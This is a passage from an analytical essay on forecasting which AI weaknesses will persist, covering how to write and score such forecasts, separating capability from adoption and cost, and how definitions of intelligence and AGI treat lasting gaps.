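This standard is demanding and fairly clear. To be 95 percent confident that a system misses fewer than 1 percent of blatant violations, testers would need to see it catch all 299 violations in a test. There may not be that many on film from real games, so testers might have to stage them. But the criteria don't limit price or special training, so a purpose-built vision system would count as much as a general language model.

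No system appears to have been given such a test by early December. If none is before the deadline, the forecast will presumably resolve as NO, but that would be weak evidence about what AI can do. Perhaps nobody thought the system worth building, since chess tournaments already have arbiters and few other people need the service. The three linked questions would help here too, if somebody agreed in advance to pay for the test.

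They also give an 80 percent chance that a general language model will beat a leading grandmaster at chess by the end of 2028. Their criteria include no rule on whether the model may call a chess engine. A model that is allowed to call one can already win by copying its moves, but otherwise the forecast depends on whether any developer wants to pay for chess training. Cotra's Pokémon forecast avoids this kind of ambiguity by allowing only a generic scaffold and no special fine-tuning.

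Ren and Khoja's criteria for films are looser. A film made by AI should be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio production, but it only has to be "pretty good", and the system doesn't have to be available to the public. Two honest judges could disagree about the quality, and outsiders might not be able to examine the system. A panel that rates the AI's films alongside studio films, without knowing which is which, would give a clearer answer.

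### How the forecasts that are due turned out

Two of Ren and Khoja's forecasts have passed their deadlines. In one, they gave an 85 percent chance that a model would score above 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the end of August 2026. Their post doesn't record the outcome, but anyone can resolve this forecast from a single published score.

For the other deadline, the end of November, Ren and Khoja gave a 60 percent chance that AI would "meaningfully" outperform most trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They would also count the prediction as correct if AI beat superforecasters (people with exceptional records at such forecasts) or leading forecasting platforms on a representative set of questions.

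The evidence supports a YES on one reading of these terms. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be chance. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. In the individual rankings, the best bot finished behind four of the professionals and ahead of the other six. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test.

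A system that ties with professionals probably does better than most people with some training. But it hasn't beaten superforecasters, and the best of 274 bots ranked first partly through luck. The forecast most likely came true, though a sceptic could object that "meaningfully" requires a larger lead. Ren and Khoja could have prevented this dispute by naming one contest and the margin they would accept.

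They also gave a 90 percent chance that AI agents would complete software tasks of eight hours or more half the time by the end of March 2027. This came true early, since Kinniment and colleagues measured time horizons of up to 27 hours in November. The forecast would have been harder to resolve in March. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it extended below the eight-hour threshold. A forecast that relies on a measurement should specify whether the central estimate or the lower end of the interval must pass the threshold.

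### Separating ability from adoption

Cotra concluded that no AI had planned a whole wedding partly because she would have heard about it. This is reasonable for something that would make the news, but the absence of reports depends on whether people have tried it and talked about it, so it is much weaker evidence for an ordinary birthday party.

People may also avoid a capable system because nobody takes responsibility for its mistakes. Konsel-Taylor (2026), in *AI can plan your dream event*, advises readers to use AI for ideas but leave the final decision to a person. She cites a survey in which one in six travellers who had used AI recommendations had been sent to a place or activity that did not exist. She has arranged events for clients, so she has a personal interest in the question, but her concern about who pays for a failed booking is fair.

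The tester should account for some of that concern by adding expected losses to the running cost. For example, if an agent has a 2 percent chance of losing a $3,000 deposit, the expected loss is $60, which is the most the parent in the earlier example was willing to pay. Any reluctance to use the system that remains after the tester has included these losses is a matter of adoption.

The distinction affects how observers grade famous predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 forecasts by mid-August and marked four as missed. Two of the misses were predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Both outcomes depended on employers' choices as well as the systems' abilities. The ledger selects the loudest public predictions, so its low success rate doesn't apply to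 more careful forecasters.

A forecaster who wants to measure ability should arrange and fund the test in advance. If the test doesn't take place, the forecast should be void. Counting a missing test as NO would reward the forecaster for choosing a task that nobody cared to try.

### When publishing a task gets it fixed

A developer that reads a precise description of a failure can train on it, as happened with several of the weaknesses on earlier lists. This is especially easy with forecasts, because developers can use good resolution criteria almost unchanged as an RL grader. Cotra notes a related bias in her own forecasts, since she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

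The simplest protection is to publish the type of task but keep the particular items hidden. The forecaster can also publish a cryptographic hash of the items, a short code computed from them that doesn't reveal them. When the items are released, anyone can use the hash to check that the forecaster didn't swap them. Each item should be used only once, because testing a commercial model sends the items to the developer's servers. Real jobs such as next month's birthday parties have an advantage, since their details don't exist until shortly before the test.

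Keeping test items secret doesn't stop a developer from training on that whole kind of task. A forecaster can estimate how much publishing a kind of task raises scores on it by choosing 40 similar kinds, publishing 20, and keeping the rest secret. Suppose models pass 10 percent of each group at first, and two years later they pass 80 percent of the published kinds and 30 percent of the secret ones. General progress would account for about 20 points of the improvement on the published kinds, and publication for about 50. The effect of publication would be larger than this estimate if training on the published kinds also helped with the secret ones.

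A forecast that a weakness will last can still be judged fairly if publicity prompts the fix. If the developer fixes the weakness cheaply once somebody points it out, and customers then use the new skill, the weakness had been neglected and a forecaster who called it uneconomic to fix was wrong. If the developer loses money on the fix but wants the attention, the forecaster may have been right about customer demand but wrong about what the developer would gain. The record should therefore include what the fix cost and how many people used the new skill, as far as outsiders can find out.

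This kind of training is harder to apply to work that no program can grade. Epoch AI and the UK's AI Security Institute both suggest entering AI in contests that people judge, such as certain essay prizes. A developer can't have the judges grade thousands of attempts during training.

### Tasks that ought to improve

A prediction that a weakness will last can also come true because AI improves more slowly than expected at everything. To show that they can pick out lasting weaknesses, forecasters also need to name comparison tasks that they expect models to master by the same date.

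The overall speed of AI progress has recently been hard to forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Alexander adds that in the summer, forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, during 2026. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November.

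Some forecasters have instead overestimated the speed of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75 percent in July.

The comparison tasks should take a person about as long as the tasks where the weakness is predicted to last, and models should start with similar scores on both. The two sets of tasks should differ in the features that are expected to make a weakness last, such as a small market or a shortage of practice data. For arranging the birthday party, one comparison might be arranging a business trip for 20 employees, which involves similar messages and bookings but has customers who pay more.

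Suppose a forecaster names five tasks that models will keep failing and five comparison tasks that they will master. If models master four of the comparison tasks and only one of the others, the forecaster evidently knew something about which weaknesses last. If they master none of the ten, progress was slow and the forecaster deserves little credit. If they master all ten, the forecaster underestimated general progress or chose the wrong features.

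A complete forecast about the party might read as follows:

> In December 2028, an independent tester will give each of the five leading models 20 parties, chosen at random from families who have signed up. The public must have been able to buy the models by October 1. The models may use a general scaffold, but no software or training made for this test. No model will succeed at 16 or more parties at an average cost of $60 or less, including failed attempts and the host's time. At least one model will pass three of the five comparison tasks. If nobody runs the test, the forecast is void.

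The ban on special training applies only to this version. For the question about dedicated training, the forecaster would lift the ban and the price limit, and ask the developer to report what it spent.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)².

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives every event a probability of 50 percent scores 0.25.

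Cotra's ten forecasts show how much wording can matter. The Pokémon and Olympiad forecasts are already settled. Suppose that by December 31 AI has made the four-minute video, the visual novel counts as done, and the wedding, the festival film and the two harder game tasks remain undone. Then eight of the ten forecasts pointed in the right direction, and only those about the birthday party and the mathematics paper are in dispute.

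A forecast of 80 percent for something that happens adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the total, as does a forecast of 20 percent for something that doesn't. A forecast that points the wrong way adds 0.64. If a judge decides that AI can organise the party and has not written the paper, all ten forecasts point the right way and Cotra scores 0.04. If the judge decides the opposite on both, she scores

(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

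Two ambiguous sentences can therefore make her score four times as high. She could be well calibrated and still get the worse score, because a forecaster whose 80 percent forecasts come true 80 percent of the time, and whose 20 percent forecasts come true 20 percent of the time, will average exactly 0.16. Such a forecaster would get all ten right only about one time in nine if the outcomes were independent, so the better score might be a sign that her probabilities were too cautious, though ten forecasts are too few to be sure.

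The forecaster should score predictions about the comparison tasks separately from predictions that a weakness will last. Scoring well on the comparison tasks but badly on the weaknesses would suggest that the forecaster understands general progress but not what makes a weakness persist.

### Existing trackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the closest thing to an official list of remaining weaknesses. Its *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* summarises a report that identified eight through expert interviews, a literature review and a workshop. They include trouble with tasks that are hard to check, long tasks, messy environments, reliability, learning on the job and original insight. For each, AISI suggests evidence that would indicate progress, such as higher scores on memory tests or papers in leading journals.

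The summary doesn't attach a price to any of these indicators. It comes closest with an experiment that took costs into account, in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine and failed to make a profit. Parts of the summary are also out of date. It gives a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete, which is roughly twice METR's latest figure. AISI does separate ability from adoption, noting that AI could be capable of most intellectual work long before it actually does that work.

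The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks AI experts and superforecasters how AI will develop and what effects it will have. Repeated surveys can show when informed people change their minds about a weakness. But if panellists estimate the probability that AI will do a task and the question doesn't specify a price, their answers can't distinguish an impossible task from one that is too expensive.

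The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, invited people in January to forecast benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion for 2026, among other things. Its description of the survey doesn't mention running costs.

ARC Prize publishes costs next to scores, which shows how quickly a skill is getting cheaper but not whether it is worth paying for, because nobody needs the puzzles solved. To identify weaknesses that aren't worth the money to fix, a tracker would have to do the same for paid work, recording each year the lowest price at which any model passes and what a competent person charges for the same job.

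## Would a lasting weakness show a limit of intelligence?

Even with a good yearly record of prices and pass rates, people would still disagree about what a lasting weakness means. Some think needing an expensive fix makes a model less intelligent. Others think the expense mostly reflects prices and demand, or that a gap only looks important because we compare models with people.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

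Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of skill with enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it through a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program may owe everything to its programmers. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving aside some averaging, each task contributes

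value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the part of the solution that the system has before it starts learning, and experience is the relevant new information it gets while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that neither the system's starting knowledge nor the simplest answer to the training examples supplies. Chollet measures all three relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. The evaluator chooses how much each task is worth, so a weakness at a task the evaluator doesn't care about hardly lowers the result.

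Suppose a person and a model reach the same skill at a task whose difficulty is 0.6 for both, and each starts with priors of 0.2. The person needs experience of 0.4, so difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience is 0.6/0.6 = 1. The model learns little from each example and needs experience of 2.8, which gives 0.6/3 = 0.2. By this measure, the model is a fifth as intelligent on the task, though it performs just as well. A developer can remove the weakness by giving the model more practice, but this doesn't make the model learn more efficiently.

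Chollet counts information, though, not money. He mentions computing, time, energy and risk only as factors that somebody could add to his formula. In the earlier example of the shipping forms, the same training data cost a hundred times as much if an expert had to label each form, but the model is equally intelligent by his formula either way.

It also matters whether a model is learning in training or from a prompt. *PotARCin* (2026), which tests whether models can reuse the rules they infer in ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, applies Chollet's term only to what a solver learns from the few examples in each puzzle. A model could learn quickly from those and still need a huge number of examples in training. Slow training does count against a system in Chollet's framework, since his own illustrations include the training of a neural network. But it doesn't show that the finished model learns slowly from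 a prompt.

A writer on the forum LessWrong made a related argument, that language models would amount to a general intelligence if developers could scale them without limit, but that this is an inefficient way to get there. On this view, models make up for missing abilities by enlarging the ones they have. Scaling could then remove every weakness in principle, but developers will run out of computing before it removes some of them. The writer's example of a lagging ability was scientific innovation. Models have since settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, which makes the example much less convincing. The argument may still hold for other skills, but supporting it would require an estimate of how much more computing each one would take.

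Chollet has also proposed a practical test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), AGI will have arrived when it is "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Google DeepMind was still offering prizes for such tasks in November 2026, so by this test AGI has not arrived.

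But poor clock reading counts against a model on the test whether the cause is neglect, cost or a true limit, so a failed test shows that a gap exists but not whether it could close. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, described the gaps that remained on the ARC-AGI tests as "persistent fundamental limitations", but by December the best systems had closed most of them.

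### Prices and demand

The break-even rule helps to separate what a weakness reveals about a model from what it reveals about the market. Most of the one-off cost of a fix is an amount of practice, d, multiplied by its price, p, so the fix pays when

n(b − r) > d × p.

Only d describes how the model learns. The price p depends on wages and chips, and the number of uses n and the value b depend on customers. The running cost r depends partly on how many tokens the model needs and partly on what a token costs.

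In the earlier language example, the developer needed at least 115,000 speakers to break even. If two languages are equally hard for a model to learn, the developer might therefore fix the weakness in one with 200,000 speakers and leave it in one with 100,000. The model is equally able to learn both, so it would be odd to call the remaining weakness a limit of its intelligence.

The Moon landings are a similar case. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, notes that NASA's share of the US federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, then halved within another five. Twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, then the landings stopped. Carlini thinks progress in language models could stall in the same way if investors lose patience. But he also says that the Moon programme relied on brute force, because 1960s technology wasn't advanced enough to sustain such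 growth. A programme can therefore become too expensive to continue because its methods are immature, as well as because demand is weak.

One way to tell these apart is to compare a model with a person in the same market. In the earlier example of the biologist's slides, a colleague could teach a new technician to recognise macrophages for $100, while a training pipeline for a model cost $4,000. Both would serve a single laboratory, so small demand can't explain the fortyfold difference in cost. The technician learns from far fewer examples, which is the kind of difference Chollet wants to measure.

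Even this comparison depends on the size of the market, because developers can copy models. A model that learns less well than a person can therefore still be cheaper to teach. If 100 laboratories prepared their slides in the same way, training a technician in each would cost $10,000 in total, while one pipeline for all of them would still cost $4,000.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* nevertheless plots scores against cost per task and treats this relationship as a key measure of efficiency. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 cost about $27 a task in its cheaper setting, while a person cost about $5, and ARC Prize expected the model's price to fall quickly. A model whose price falls because it needs fewer tokens has become more efficient, but cheaper chips can lower the price without making the model more intelligent.

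### People as the yardstick

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People also have uneven abilities, and models seem jagged only because their pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours. To measure the difference, the researchers propose expressing each of a model's scores as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

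zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the average and standard deviation of people's scores. Any z-score beyond a limit, such as 3 or −3, is set to that limit so that extreme results don't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores across all tasks.

Their worked example uses two tests, a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and ARC-AGI-1.

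| Model | Mathematics (people average 6.24) | z | ARC-AGI-1 (people average 64.2%) | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.2 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks and less jagged, because it improved more where it had been weak. But the result depends heavily on whose scores set the human average. The AIME figures come from strong students who had to qualify for the competition. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would rise to about 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

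The index also can't show whether a weakness has lasted. A model that is equally bad at everything has a J of zero. If a model stays one standard deviation below people at reading clocks while its mathematics improves from one standard deviation above them to three, J goes from 1 to 2. To find lasting weaknesses, researchers would need to track the lowest z-scores from one model to the next.

Chollet accepts people as the standard, since human tasks are the only ones we know how to assess, but he stresses that human intelligence is specialised too. People can't picture shapes in four dimensions, and they struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads. They are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest one.

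If people were judged against language models, mental multiplication would count as a lasting human weakness. Many people could get much better at it with enough practice, but a calculator costs a few dollars, so the practice isn't worth the effort. The difficulty also comes from the small working memory of the human mind. A weakness can therefore reveal something about a system even if it isn't worth fixing.

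Morris and colleagues expect models to stay jagged, but they acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system could teach itself whatever it lacked. Such a system might still leave some weaknesses alone because fixing them wouldn't be worth the effort, just as most people never practise multiplying ten-digit numbers.

### How much one gap counts

Whether a single lasting gap rules out general intelligence depends on the definition. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten cognitive abilities, based on a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, with each ability worth a tenth of the total. A system needs 100 percent to count as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent.

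Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They warn that a system could score 90 percent overall and zero for memory, and that the high total would hide a form of "amnesia". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) likewise distinguishes systems that beat the median person on all ten cognitive faculties it lists from those that fall short on at least one.

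The method of averaging matters as much as the list of abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models' scores under several averaging rules, some of which penalise unevenness more than others. Suppose a system scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 10 percent on the tenth. Its ordinary average is 91 percent, its geometric mean is 79 percent, its harmonic mean is 53 percent, and its lowest score is 10 percent. The same scores can therefore support calling the system nearly general or far from it, depending on which reasonable average is used.

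OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a weakness isn't worth fixing because few people would pay for the fix, it affects very little of that work, so it can hardly count against a system. The exception is valuable work that a model could do only at a running cost above a person's wage. ARC-AGI scores can't show whether a model meets this definition. According to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes, OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional tasks.

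Hendrycks and colleagues keep AGI separate from economic value, since an iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. They use another term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks better and more affordably than people. Weaknesses that are uneconomic to fix matter most for Replacement AI, because a system hasn't replaced people at a task that costs more to automate than to leave with them.

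The table applies three of these standards to some possible lasting weaknesses.

| Lasting weakness | Chollet's practical test | Ten abilities | Most valuable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading clocks and gauges | Counts | Probably lowers the visual score | Hardly counts |
| Remembering lessons from last month's work | Counts | Costs up to 10 points | Counts, since many jobs depend on it |
| Translating a language with 10,000 speakers | Doesn't count, since most people can't do it either | Not tested | Hardly counts |

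A standard that allows no gaps may be met too late to help people anticipate AI's effects on society. *On Jaggedness* (2026) argues that when abilities are very uneven, the worst one is a lagging indicator. By the time a model's weakest ability matches a person's, its other abilities will be far ahead, and much of the effect on jobs and science may already have happened.

### The model alone or with its tools

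A model may fail a task on its own but succeed with a notebook, a search engine or a program written by engineers. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions based on psychological tests don't state whether prompted performance is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues call very long prompts a "contortion" that makes up for missing memory, and say the same of searches that make up for unreliable recall. They argue that long prompts take a lot of computation and fail on work that builds up over weeks. The weakness remains where that is true, but their objection is less persuasive where notes work as well as memory would, because people also rely on diaries and reference books.

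The scaffold can greatly affect a model's score. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 percent. But a scaffold that works on one task may not help on another. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a scaffold that raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from zero to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. The ARC Prize Foundation therefore excludes scaffolds designed for the test from its official scores, since results obtained with them partly measure the intelligence of the engineers.

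Chollet's formula suggests counting knowledge that engineers put into a scaffold as part of the system's priors. A strategy for a particular game should therefore count against the system, while a general tool for taking notes should hardly count. To tell the two apart, a tester can try the scaffold on tasks its builders have never seen. The people in the comparison should have similar tools. Morris and colleagues compare a model on its own with unaided people, but they also recommend measuring the complete system.

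This line can move over time. Writing out the steps of an answer began as a way of prompting models, and OpenAI later built it into o1. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will keep moving into the models that companies sell. A weakness that looks like a limit of the model alone may then disappear in the next version.

It also matters who improves the system. The LessWrong post *arc agi is a genuine agi test but o3 cheated* objects that o3 didn't decide to practise ARC puzzles. People ran the training for it, and a system that needed such help with many other skills would not be general. This objection will weaken if models learn to train themselves. A model that noticed it couldn't read a gauge, generated practice images and trained on them would be acquiring the skill itself, even if somebody else paid for the computing.

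For practical purposes, the system can include people. *On Jaggedness* describes a hypothetical job that succeeds only if all three of its steps do. A model succeeds at two of the steps 99 percent of the time but at the third only 30 percent of the time, while a person succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time. The model alone finishes 29 percent of jobs and the person alone finishes 73 percent. If the person takes over the third step, they finish 88 percent together. The model's weakness then matters little, provided that the work divides neatly and handing over the step takes little effort.

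### Has anyone found an upper limit?

Carlini argues that nobody has found a clear upper limit on what language models can do. Physics explains why no tower or hot-air balloon can reach the Moon, but he knows of no comparable law for these models. Critics have claimed that models would never do certain things, and models have repeatedly gone on to do them. For example, models trained on the games of weak chess players have learned to play better than any of those players, though critics had said that a model could never do better than its training data.

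In March 2025, the last barrier Carlini could think of was the creation of new knowledge. The mathematical discoveries that models made in 2026 are hard to describe as anything else, so models have passed that barrier too. The theorems about computation don't contradict him, because they either concern answers given in a single pass or apply equally to people and ordinary programs.

His argument doesn't rule out a limit. Carlini himself believes something fundamental will eventually stop the rapid growth in ability, though he has no idea what, and he considers a plateau of several years possible. The record of supposed limits that models have passed is also selective, like the old lists of failures, because people tend to place such limits at tasks that are easy to test.

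A particular weakness may last even if models could overcome it. Carlini separates what models "can not" do from what they "currently do not" do, and a weakness that isn't worth the cost of fixing can stay in the second group for decades. He dismisses complaints that models need far more data than people, because developers will have enough data for the next few years. That is a good answer for skills with plentiful data, but not for reading one laboratory's slides or a language that few people write.

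Carlini asks anyone who believes in a fundamental limit to name it in advance and say what result would change their mind. He offered to write a paper with any sceptic who could propose a set of simple tasks that they expected future models to still fail, and gave the models a 70 percent chance of solving them within a year or two. If the models failed, the sceptic would have found a lasting weakness, but would still need to find out how hard it would be to fix before calling it a limit.
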